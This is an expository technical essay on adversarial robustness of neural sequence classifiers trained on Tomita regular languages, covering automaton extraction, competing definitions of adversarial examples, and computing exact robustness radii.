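# Adversarial robustness of sequence classifiers that implement finite automata

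## Finite automata, the networks that imitate them, and the test languages

A sequence classifier takes a string of symbols, such as the characters of a word or the events in a log file, and returns a label for the whole string. In the simplest case, the label is either "accept" or "reject". Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct labels when someone alters its input to make it fail. This is hard to study for text or speech because people can disagree about the correct label of an altered input. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a neural network on examples labeled by a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states. The automaton determines the correct label of every possible string, so anyone can check the network's answer on any string.

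In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) trace the link between neural networks and automata to 1956, when Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky formalised finite automata partly as a discrete model of neural networks.

### Strings, languages and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, here {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and the empty string has none. A language is a set of strings, here the strings whose correct label is "accept".

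A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The machine begins in the start state and applies the transition function once per symbol. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends, and rejects it otherwise. Its only memory is the current state, so it needs no more memory for a long string than for a short one. The languages that DFAs recognise are called the regular languages.

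The running example is Tomita-4, the language of all strings that do not contain bbb. Its DFA has four states. State 1, the start state, means that the string so far does not end in b. State 2 means that it ends in exactly one b, and state 3 in exactly two. These three states accept. State 4 means that bbb has occurred, and it rejects. The symbol a sends states 1, 2 and 3 to state 1. The symbol b sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Both symbols send state 4 to itself, so it is an absorbing state, and the label can no longer change once the DFA reaches it.

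The machine passes through states 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 on the string abbab and accepts it. On abbba, it passes through 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and rejects. It reaches state 4 before reading the last a, and neither that a nor any later symbol can make it accept.

The same machine can be written as two matrices of zeros and ones, one for each input symbol. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if that symbol moves the machine from state i to state j, and 0 otherwise. Each row has exactly one 1 because the machine is deterministic.

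```
      A_a               A_b            A = A_a + A_b
  1  0  0  0        0  1  0  0          1  1  0  0
  1  0  0  0        0  0  1  0          1  0  1  0
  1  0  0  0        0  0  0  1          1  0  0  1
  0  0  0  1        0  0  0  1          0  0  0  2
```

Entry (i, j) of the sum A counts the one-symbol strings that lead from state i to state j. The same entry of A² counts the two-symbol strings, because a two-step path from i to j goes through some state k, and matrix multiplication sums over all k. In general, Aᴺ counts the strings of length N. Let p be the row vector with a 1 at the start state, and q the column vector with a 1 at each accepting state. Then p·Aᴺ·q is the number of accepted strings of length N. Zhang, Wang and Giles (2020), in *Adversarial Models for Deterministic Finite Automata*, base their comparison of whole languages on this formula. For Tomita-4, the formula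 gives the following.

| Length | Strings ending in state 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

From length 4 on, each number in the last column is the sum of the three above it, because every accepted string of at least three symbols ends in a, ab or abb, and any accepted string can come before that ending. These are the Tribonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.839 per symbol. The number of all strings doubles with each symbol, so the accepted share shrinks from 24 of 32 at length 5 to 504 of 1,024 at length 10.

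### The seven Tomita grammars

Tomita-4 is one of seven small languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982, which became the standard test set in this literature. Authors call them "grammars", using the word for both the rule and the language it defines. The languages are popular partly because the true DFA for each is known, so one can check a network's results against it. In the table, an asterisk means "repeated any number of times, including none". The state counts are for the minimal DFA, the one with the fewest states, and the last two columns come from the matrix formula.

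| No. | Accepted strings | States | Class | Accepted at length 4 (of 16) | Accepted at length 20 (of 1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a*` | 2 | polynomial | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `(ab)*` | 3 | polynomial | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | an odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 5 | exponential | 10 | 93,760 |
| 4 | no bbb | 4 | exponential | 13 | 223,317 |
| 5 | an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 | proportional | 8 | 524,288 |
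| 6 | number of b's minus number of a's is a multiple of 3 | 3 | proportional | 6 | 349,526 |
| 7 | `b*a*b*a*` | 5 | polynomial | 15 | 1,351 |

The original papers differ in notation, so a reader who consults them should check it first. Several use 0 and 1, and forbid 000 in grammar 4. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does this in its list of grammars, but elsewhere describes grammar 4 as the strings without 111. Merrill and Tsilivis keep the letters a and b but forbid aaa. Exchanging the two symbols changes only the machine's labels, but it makes a result about a particular substring easy to misread.

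The classes in the fourth column come from Wang and colleagues, who sorted regular languages over two symbols by how fast the number of accepted strings grows with length N. In the polynomial class, this number grows like a polynomial in N. In the exponential class, it grows like bᴺ with b below 2, and in the proportional class, it grows in proportion to 2ᴺ, the number of all strings of length N. Tomita-5 is a slightly unusual member of the proportional class because it accepts half of all strings at even lengths and none at odd lengths.

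This classification is based on a measure called entropy. When all 2ᴺ strings of length N are placed in random order, some neighbouring strings have different labels. The entropy is the limit, as N grows, of (1/N)·log₂ of the expected number of such pairs. It is 0 for the polynomial class, log₂ b for the exponential class (about 0.88 for Tomita-4) and 1 for the proportional class. These values describe long strings, and a grammar can behave differently on short ones. Tomita-7 accepts every string of length 4 except abab, more than any other grammar in the set, but only about one in 800 strings of length 20.

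If the accepted share shrinks to zero as strings get longer, almost all long strings must end in a state from which no accepting state can be reached, and a minimal DFA has only one such state. Grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 therefore each have a single absorbing state, which is rejecting. Grammars 5 and 6 have no absorbing state, so the beginning of a string never determines its label, because after any prefix some continuations lead to acceptance and others to rejection.

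### A recurrent network as a state machine

A recurrent neural network (RNN) also takes in a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it holds a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and it computes the next hidden vector from the current one and the incoming symbol x. In the simple design that Merrill and Tsilivis use, the update is

h_next = tanh(U·h + V·x),

where U and V are matrices of trained weights and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last symbol, a linear threshold on h decides between "accept" and "reject". The correspondence with a DFA is direct. The hidden vector plays the state, the update plays the transition function, and the threshold plays the set of accepting states. What is missing is finiteness, since h can take any of a continuum of values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using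 Queries and Counterexamples*, accordingly treat such a network as a deterministic state machine with possibly infinitely many states.

One architecture comes closer still. In a second-order RNN the update multiplies hidden values and input values together:

h_i,next = σ( Σ_j,k W_ijk · h_j · x_k ),

where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The input vector x has a single 1, at the place of the current symbol. The symbol a thus selects one slice of the weight array W and the symbol b selects another, and each slice is a matrix that multiplies the hidden vector, much as A_a and A_b act on the states of Tomita-4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, chose this architecture because its form mirrors a table of state transitions.

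The claim that a network "implements" a DFA can vary in strength. A network can implement one exactly, by construction. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, cite a theorem by Mali and colleagues that a second-order RNN with n + 1 neurons and bounded precision can simulate any DFA with n states, so five neurons would be enough for Tomita-4. Merrill and Tsilivis work with another exact case, the saturated network. In the limit as the weights of a simple RNN grow without bound, tanh returns only −1 or +1. A network with d neurons then has at most 2ᵈ hidden vectors, and because this set is finite, the update rule is a DFA transition function.

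In a trained network, the weights stay finite, and the hidden vectors gather near the saturated ones without reaching them. Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple RNNs on Tomita strings of length 100, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on longer held-out strings within a few epochs. This is good evidence that the networks learned these small languages, but a finite test covers a vanishingly small part of an infinite language. Weiss and colleagues found networks with perfect training and test scores that had not learned the intended language. A perfect score also doesn't show whether a network still tracks the correct state when there is noise in the hidden vector.

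A network that matches the automaton only on short strings is a still weaker imitation. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained small transformers on strings of length 32. Transformers process all positions of a string at once instead of updating a hidden vector. One of the languages was Parity, the binary strings with an odd number of ones, which is closely related to Tomita-5. The transformers trained on it did not implement the two-state machine for Parity. On strings of length 100, their accuracy over the last ten positions was 0.458, and they processed about 17 symbols on average before their first mistake.

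Some networks can also do more than a finite automaton. The LSTM, a recurrent network with an additional memory cell, can keep an unbounded running count, which requires infinitely many states. Merrill and Tsilivis caution that a DFA extracted from an LSTM may be only a finite approximation of more complex behavior.

### Getting an automaton out of a network

An extracted automaton is an automaton built from a trained network to imitate its decisions. The two main extraction methods are clustering the network's hidden vectors and querying the network while treating it mainly as a black box.

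Clustering assumes that the hidden vectors of a well-trained network form separate clusters, each representing a state. In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues ran the trained network on many strings and collected the hidden vector after every symbol. They sorted the vectors into K groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres. For each group and symbol, they counted which groups the next vectors fell into and kept only the most frequent one as the transition. They then minimized the resulting automaton with a textbook algorithm.

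A weakness of this method is that the user must choose K, the number of clusters, beforehand. Suppose the user chooses three clusters for Tomita-4, and the vectors for states 2 and 3 fall in the same one. The symbol b then sometimes leads from that cluster back to itself and sometimes to state 4, so a deterministic network appears random. John Kolen had raised a deeper version of this problem in 1994. He argued that nearby hidden vectors can diverge exponentially fast, in which case no partition of the space yields true states. Wang and colleagues responded with experiments in which they varied the initial hidden vector at random, and found that its influence faded once K was large enough.

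That answer covered only second-order networks. In 2018, Wang and colleagues extended the work to other architectures, running 130 extractions for each network type and grammar. On Tomita-5 and Tomita-6, only the second-order RNN and a close approximation to it ever yielded the correct DFA. The LSTM and the GRU, a related gated network, failed even though they had learned their training sets perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the clustering method, which relies on distance and could miss states that these networks do separate.

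Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing K. They build a tree with one state for every prefix of a sample of strings, then merge two states if both accept or both reject and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. This method recovered matching automata for all seven grammars.

The black-box route uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a DFA from a teacher who answers two sorts of question. A membership query asks for the label of one string. An equivalence query proposes a whole DFA, and the teacher either agrees or returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposal is wrong. The algorithm keeps its answers in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and each entry is the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state. For Tomita-4 four prefixes and three suffixes are enough:

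| Prefix | + nothing | + b | + bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| b | accept | accept | reject |
| bb | accept | reject | reject |
| bbb | reject | reject | reject |

Each of the four different rows corresponds to a state. To find the transitions, we add one symbol to a state's prefix and see which state has the same row. For example, the prefix ba has the same row as the empty string, so a leads from state 2 back to state 1.

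Weiss and colleagues used the RNN as the teacher for L*. They answer membership queries by running the network. Equivalence queries are harder. For these, they compare the proposed DFA with a coarse second automaton, which they build by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it to find out which is wrong. If the proposed DFA is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the division was too coarse, the method splits a region. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the proposed DFA and the network differ, and every state of the final automaton corresponds to a concrete input. However, the final DFA is not guaranteed to match the network, since the two automata can agree with each other and both differ from it. For some networks the process also continued past 30,000 states, so they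 set a time or size limit and used the last proposed DFA.

Dave and colleagues compared L* with clustering on 3,600 networks. The two methods gave similar results on the Tomita grammars when the networks were perfectly trained. When training was stopped early, at between 85% and 90% accuracy, L* produced automata with more than 100 states for Tomita-5 and Tomita-6, while clustering stayed close to the true number. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the more stable method. This conclusion calls for some caution, because they scored the extracted DFAs by accuracy on labelled test strings and, for clustering, kept the best of five candidates. A half-trained network makes many mistakes, so a large automaton may describe it accurately. Clustering is preferable for recovering the grammar, but someone looking for the network's errors has reason to want an automaton that preserves them.

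### Fidelity, and two extensions

The measure that separates these two aims is fidelity, the share of inputs on which an extracted automaton and its network agree:

fidelity = (number of strings in the sample X that both label alike) / (number of strings in X).

Fidelity is computed without reference to the true language, so an extracted DFA can score highly even when the network is often wrong. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), who call fidelity the consistency rate, report a transformer that was right on Parity only half the time and an extracted DFA that agreed with it on over 99% of strings. Fidelity also depends on the sample. A one-state machine that rejects everything would agree with a perfect Tomita-7 network on 99.9% of all strings of length 20, which is why Zhang and colleagues balance their samples between accepted and rejected strings.

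Extraction is a separate problem for transformers because they have no update from one hidden vector to the next. Zhang and colleagues train an RNN to imitate the transformer's internal representations and then apply L* to the RNN. They recovered Tomita-4 exactly, but the transformers did not learn Tomita-5 or Tomita-6. Adriaensen and Maene consider the intermediate RNN redundant and object that the resulting automaton reflects the RNN's states rather than the transformer's. They work directly with the transformer's activations just before the output layer. In their account, one pass through a transformer corresponds to the generalised transition function, which maps the start state and a whole string to the final state in a single step. They extract Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states may carry any label instead of just "accept" or "reject".

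The other extension is to infinite alphabets. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label the transitions with intervals of real numbers instead of single symbols, and learn the automaton by merging states from recorded runs of the network. Their test set, "Tomita 2.0", replaces a with any number from 0 to 10 and b with any number from −10 up to but excluding 0. Its fourth language forbids three negative numbers in a row. The user has to divide the numbers into classes in advance, and the method cannot produce a faithful automaton if the division is too coarse.

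## Why the usual definition of an adversarial example fits strings poorly

A robustness test for a trained network can make a small change to a string that the network classifies correctly, then check the network's new answer against the true DFA. The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where a small enough change doesn't affect the correct answer. In a regular language, however, changing one symbol can change the correct answer from "accept" to "reject", and the network should then change its answer too.

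### The definition and what it takes for granted

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in work on image classifiers. Most papers state the idea as an optimisation problem. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give in *Adversarial Models for Deterministic Finite Automata*, an adversarial example is an input x that solves

maximise L(x, f) over all x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε.

Here x₀ is an ordinary input, f is the model, and ε is the largest permitted change. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. Another common version replaces the fixed limit with a search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Neither version includes the correct label of the altered input, and both assume it is the same as the label of x₀.

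In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) state two requirements for this assumption. First, the oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct label of an altered input, must give that input the same label as the original. Second, the distance measure must assign small distances only to changes that the oracle would not detect.

Images seem to supply both an oracle and a distance. The oracle is nominally a person who looks at the picture, but in practice researchers reuse the original's label instead of showing every altered picture to a person. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists three distances in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. If every pixel of a cat picture becomes very slightly brighter, L∞ is tiny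 and the picture still shows a cat. The small distance justifies reusing the original label, so it mostly replaces the oracle's judgment.

Each symbol in a string is either a or b, and the smallest possible change replaces, inserts or deletes a whole symbol. Strings therefore have no equivalent of a slight change in an image's brightness.

### Words, codons and other discrete inputs

The first attempts on text kept the image definition and changed only the distance. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues suggested measuring distance by the number of altered steps in the sequence. They attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each word as a vector, and the attack computes how the output responds to changes in each coordinate of that vector. It then replaces the word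 with the dictionary word that lies closest to the direction that pushes the output toward the wrong label, and repeats this with other words until the label flips. On average it replaced 9.18 words in reviews with a mean length of 71.06 words, and made the network misclassify all of the roughly 2,000 training reviews.

In the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent". The result is ungrammatical, but a reader would still call it negative. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work. They also report no check that people would give the altered reviews their original labels, which is far from certain after nine words have been replaced with ones that strongly suggest the opposite opinion.

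Later work added the missing condition to the definition. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) require a perturbation in machine translation to preserve the meaning of the source sentence while destroying the meaning of the translation. Without the first requirement, they point out, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial". They score an attack by adding the similarity of the original and altered source sentences to the relative loss in translation quality, each measured from 0 to 1. A total above 1 means the attack damaged the output more than the input.

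On French–English translation with a word-based LSTM, an unrestricted attack kept the source similarity at 0.74 and reduced the translation score by 0.26 of its value. These sum to almost exactly 1, so the attack damaged the input about as much as the output. An attack that mostly swapped letters within a word kept the similarity at 0.87 and still reduced the score by 0.24, for a total of 1.10. These figures come from an automatic measure of character overlap, used in place of human judgement. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, says such substitutes are needed because there is no canonical distance between sentences.

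Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues give a more general definition in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021). They define a synonymous adversarial example as an input x′ that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class while d(x, x′) stays below a bound. The user supplies the distance d, which must be small when two inputs are equivalent for the purposes of the task. In one of their tasks, a classifier had to tell mouse gene segments from scrambled ones. A codon, a group of three DNA letters, often has synonyms that encode the same amino acid, so they set d to 0 for two sequences related by synonymous substitutions and to infinity for all others. Changing 9–10% of the letters in this way reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

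This works because certain biological units can be exchanged anywhere without altering the protein. The Tomita grammars have no such units, because if a and b were interchangeable in every context, a string's label could depend only on its length. In a language over two symbols, whether an edit is harmless therefore depends on the rest of the string, and the only way to find out is to query the oracle.

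### When every edit changes the answer

Wang and colleagues wrote the oracle into the definition. Let λ(x) be the label that the true DFA gives to x, and let r(x) be the edit distance from x to the nearest string with a different label. The network is robust at x if there is no string x′ such that

- x′ lies within distance r(x) of x,
- λ(x′) = λ(x), and
- the network prefers some other label for x′.

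This is a clean definition, and for some languages it has almost no content. The argument runs as follows.

1. An adversarial string must keep the true label of the original.
2. The smallest change to a string is one edit, and a test that stops at the nearest differently labelled string may permit no more than that.
3. In some languages, every single edit of an accepted string changes its true label.
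4. The accepted strings of such a language therefore have no admissible perturbation, and any model that classifies them correctly counts as robust on them.

The conclusion holds even for a model that has memorised the accepted strings in the test set and guesses at random on everything else. Such a model would get a perfect robustness score on those accepted strings.

Tomita-5, which accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, is the obvious case to try. Inserting or deleting a symbol makes one of the two counts odd. Replacing one symbol by the other makes both odd. No single edit of an accepted string leaves it accepted. Rejected strings behave differently, as one can see by going through the possible combinations of even and odd:

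| Number of a's | Number of b's | True label | After replacing one symbol | After inserting or deleting an a | After inserting or deleting a b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| odd | odd | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| odd | even | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| even | odd | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Every kind of rejected string has edits that keep it rejected. For example, the DFA rejects both ab and aab, so a network that rejects ab but accepts aab has failed at a distance of one edit, exactly as the definition describes. The argument therefore holds only for the accepted strings of Tomita-5.

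The result also depends on which edits the test permits. In their comparative study of rule extraction, Wang and colleagues allow only substitutions and state that flipping any symbol of a Tomita-5 string gives it the opposite label. This is true of every even-length string, accepted or rejected, so the neighbourhood of each one is empty. At odd lengths every string is rejected, so no substitution changes a label.

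Among the other grammars, premise 3 is strictly true of Tomita-2, the repetitions of ab, and of Tomita-6, where a single edit changes the difference between the numbers of a's and b's by 1 or 2, never by a multiple of 3. It is nearly true of Tomita-1. For example, the string of eight a's has 19 different neighbours at one edit, and the DFA rejects all of them except the strings of seven and nine a's. Wang and colleagues restricted their robustness experiments to grammars 3, 4 and 7 because the accepted strings of the other four lie on the boundary.

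The usual definition fits the running example, Tomita-4, fairly well. The accepted string abbab has 16 different neighbours one edit away. Twelve of them, including every string made by inserting an a or removing a b, are still free of the forbidden pattern bbb, so a tester has 12 admissible perturbations to try. The other four, such as abbb, contain the pattern. How poorly the definition fits depends on the language, and the fit can be worse for a language as simple as "only a's" than for one with more states.

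### Average edit distance

It would be convenient to have one number per language that tells how much room there is for harmless changes. Wang and colleagues propose the average edit distance, both as a way to measure perturbations and as a measure of a grammar's complexity. For strings of length N it is

Dᴺ = ½ · (mean distance from an accepted string to the nearest rejected one + mean distance from a rejected string to the nearest accepted one),

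where both strings in each pair have length N. The average edit distance of the grammar is the limit of Dᴺ as N grows. Since the length is fixed, Wang and colleagues in the comparative study count only substitutions, and both papers print the same values:

| Grammar | Length 8 | Length 10 | Length 12 | Length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita-1 and Tomita-2 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Tomita-3 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
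| Tomita-4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Tomita-5 and Tomita-6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomita-7 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.75 |

Average edit distance distinguishes languages that have similar entropies at these lengths, though it takes much longer to compute. At length 8, the entropies of grammars 3 to 7 all lie between 0.85 and 0.88, but the average edit distance is exactly 1 for grammar 5 and visibly larger for grammars 3, 4 and 7. Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller average edit distance makes a grammar harder to learn robustly.

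However, the number can be a misleading guide to how much room a grammar's strings have for harmless changes. For example, the only string of length 8 that Tomita-1 accepts is aaaaaaaa. One substitution turns it into a rejected string, so the first mean is 1. The distance from each of the other 255 strings to aaaaaaaa is the number of b's it contains. The 256 strings of length 8 contain 8 · 128 = 1,024 b's in total, so the second mean is 1,024/255, or about 4.02. The average of the two means is the 2.51 in the table. But only rejected strings have any room for harmless substitutions, because every substitution in the accepted string changes its label.

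Tomita-4 has the opposite problem. Of its 149 accepted strings of length 8, 121 are one substitution away from rejection, 27 are two away, and aaaaaaaa is three away, for a mean of 1.19. The mean for the 107 rejected strings is 1.12. Tomita-4 gives an attacker more label-preserving substitutions than Tomita-5 does, even though its overall mean of 1.16 is close to Tomita-5's 1.00. The mean reflects only the distance to the nearest string with a different label, and a string can have one such neighbour among many that keep its label. The number of neighbours that keep the label is the useful quantity for a robustness test.

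The limit is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues sort the grammars into those with an infinite limit (1, 2 and 7), those with a limit above 1 (3 and 4) and those with a limit of exactly 1 (5 and 6). For Tomita-4, "above 1" is correct but too weak, because the distance from a typical rejected string to the language grows without bound, though more slowly than in grammars 1 and 2. Longer random strings contain more separate runs of bbb, and each run must be repaired separately, which takes roughly one substitution per 14 symbols.

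### Is a DFA immune?

Another argument for abandoning the usual definition is based on the machine rather than the language. Zhang and colleagues write that determinism makes a DFA "naturally immune" to adversarial examples. They then perturb the machine's transitions rather than its input.

The DFA has no adversarial examples because its answer is correct by definition. If the machine f and the oracle λ are the same DFA, they agree on every string. Any other exact implementation, including a network that had learned the language perfectly, would be immune for the same reason. Determinism does not explain the immunity, because trained recurrent networks are also deterministic and do have adversarial examples.

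The immunity ends when something other than the classifier defines the true labels. Suppose an engineer specifies the four-state DFA for Tomita-4 but gets one transition wrong, so that the symbol a leads from state 4 back to state 1. The faulty machine rejects only strings that end in bbb, so it classifies abbb correctly. Adding an a at the end gives abbba, which still contains bbb and should still be rejected, but the faulty machine accepts it. The string abbba is therefore an adversarial example under the usual definition, because it is one edit away from a correctly classified string with the same true label.

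Extracted automata carry the same risk. When Wang and colleagues extracted DFAs from second-order RNNs with perfect test accuracy, the share of correct DFAs ranged from 100% on Tomita-1 to 50% on Tomita-3 and averaged 75% across the seven grammars. About a quarter of the DFAs were wrong about some strings, even though these networks were the easiest to extract from. These errors matter because the same paper proposes using an extracted DFA as a surrogate oracle when the true one is unknown. Whenever the surrogate is wrong and the network is right, the test will count a failure that did not happen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with an extracted DFA as the oracle, the procedure measures fidelity instead of robustness.

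### What an exact oracle changes

One can object that adversarial examples are better defined for regular languages than for photographs, because a formal language has an exact oracle for the correct label. Image researchers have no such oracle, so they make only tiny changes to keep the original label valid. On this view, the only part of the usual definition that fits strings poorly is the limit on the size of the change.

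Learning theory offers a way to examine the objection, because it distinguishes two notions that the image definition runs together. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider strings of n bits, a true function c, a model h and an attacker who may flip up to ρ bits. Let B(x) be the set of strings that the attacker can reach from x. The two kinds of risk are

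constant in the ball: the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x);

exact in the ball: the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z).

The two versions differ only in the label they compare with the model's answer. The constant version uses the original string's label, as image researchers do, and the exact version uses the true label of the altered string. Gourdeau and colleagues show that the constant version can fail badly on parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is even or odd. One flip in that set reverses the label, so the true function itself has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible value. Tomita-5 restricted to an even length is a parity function, because an even number of b's then guarantees an even number of a's.

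We can apply the definitions to two models, using an accepted Tomita-5 string and allowing one edit. The first model is the true DFA. The second correctly accepts the string but wrongly accepts all of its neighbours too.

| Definition | True DFA | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in the ball | fails | passes |
| Oracle-based, label preserved | passes | passes |
| Exact in the ball | passes | fails |

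The image definition gives the opposite of the correct verdicts. The oracle-based definition of Wang and colleagues avoids this error but cannot tell the two models apart, because the neighbourhood is again empty. Only the exact definition separates them correctly. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* adopts it, and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) prefers it for problems with considerable probability mass near the decision boundary. Tomita-5 reasonably fits that description. The exact definition usually has the disadvantage of requiring knowledge of the true function outside the training set, but a known DFA provides it.

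So the objection is largely right. Strings from a known regular language have true labels to test against, and premise 1 of the empty-neighbourhood argument is optional. We can drop it and count any error near x, or keep it and permit two edits. Any two substitutions at different positions turn an accepted Tomita-5 string into another accepted one, so a string of length 8 has 28 admissible neighbours. Changing two symbols out of eight would be a large change by the standards of images, but the reason for requiring small changes was to preserve the label, and here we can check the label with the oracle. Security doesn't require small changes either. Serban and colleagues point out that early attacks on spam filters could change every character of an email, and that the size of a perturbation makes no difference to its security impact, because a machine cannot distinguish large perturbations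 from small ones.

The exact version of the definition is hard to satisfy. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how the examples are distributed, no non-trivial class of functions can be learned robustly from a reasonable number of examples, even against an attacker who flips only one bit. In their simplest case, the true rule copies either the first or the second bit of the string. If the two bits agree in every training example, no amount of data can show which rule is true, but flipping either bit makes the rules disagree. Whatever the learner outputs, its robust risk is at least ½ for one of the rules. A model can therefore make no errors on the strings it normally receives and still have a high risk under this definition.

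The other problem appears when the radius grows. A wider ball includes more distant strings, until the test checks only whether the model correctly classifies every string, which is not specific to adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues state that condition separately, as the equivalence of the network and the oracle.

### Adversarial failure and ordinary failure

The definition therefore still needs a limit on distance, because without one robustness would be the same as accuracy. Even with a limit of one edit, the two are easy to confuse when the test strings are longer than the training strings, because recurrent networks often make errors on long inputs. If a network is already unreliable at length 200, a search around a string of that length will find errors that have little to do with the edit.

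A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. A random string of length 200 has about 500 different neighbours at one edit. Nearly all such strings contain bbb in several places, so Tomita-4 still rejects them after a single edit, and practically all 500 neighbours are admissible. If a network errs on 1% of strings of this length and the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one error among the neighbours is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. With an error rate of 0.1% it is still 39%. Real errors cluster, which changes the figures, but a tester who reports only whether the network misclassified any neighbour would call this network extremely fragile even though the edits did not make errors more likely.

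Wang and colleagues tested robustness under these conditions, training on short strings and testing at length 200. They first checked that the network classified each original string correctly, but they did not check the neighbours, which are just as long and which the network may misclassify because of their length. They attribute their worst result, for a simple recurrent network on Tomita-3, to the network's inability to generalise to long strings.

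A control with random changes helps to separate the two. Kuleshov and colleagues included one for Yelp reviews, where an LSTM's accuracy was 94.7% on the original texts, 94.5% after random changes and 33.2% after changes chosen by the attack. The random changes did almost no harm, so one can attribute the drop to the attacker's choice. A control is even easier to arrange for regular languages, because one can draw random strings with the same length and true label as the edited ones and compare the network's error rates on both sets. More errors on the edited strings would suggest a weakness near the original, while equal rates would suggest an effect of length.

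## Measuring robustness against an exactly known language

A string's robustness radius under a DFA is the least number of edits that changes the DFA's label. This is the string's distance from the boundary of the language, and knowing it makes a network's errors near the string easier to interpret. When the DFA is known, a short search finds the radius exactly.

### The robustness radius as a shortest path

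The search takes place on a graph. Each node pairs a position in the original string with a state of the DFA. Node (i, s) means that we have dealt with the first i symbols, and that the edited string so far has brought the DFA to state s. Four moves lead out of a node:

- keep the next symbol, which advances the position and moves the DFA as usual, at cost 0;
- replace the next symbol, which advances the position and moves the DFA by the new symbol, at cost 1;
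- delete the next symbol, which advances the position and leaves the state alone, at cost 1;
- insert a symbol, which moves the DFA and leaves the position alone, at cost 1.

Every path from position 0 and the start state to the end of the string represents an edited string. The radius is the smallest number of edits on any such path that ends in a state with the other label.

For Tomita-4 and the accepted string abbab, the search fills in the following table. Each entry is the minimum number of edits needed for that part of the string to leave the DFA in the given state.

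| Part of abbab dealt with | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 (reject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| abb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| abba | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| abbab | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row has a 1 under state 4, so abbab has radius 1. Tracing the path backwards gives the edit, for example inserting a third b after abb. For aaaaa, every row is the same as the first, because each a we keep sends states 1, 2 and 3 back to state 1. The entry under state 4 stays at 3, so aaaaa has radius 3, and aabbb is one of the nearest rejected strings.

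To turn a rejected string into an accepted one, the edits must produce a path that ends in state 1, 2 or 3. State 4 is absorbing, so the path can never enter it, and the edits must break up every run of three or more b's. A run of r b's needs r/3 edits, rounded down. For example, two replacements turn bbbbbb into bbabba. A random string of length 200 needs about 14 edits on average.

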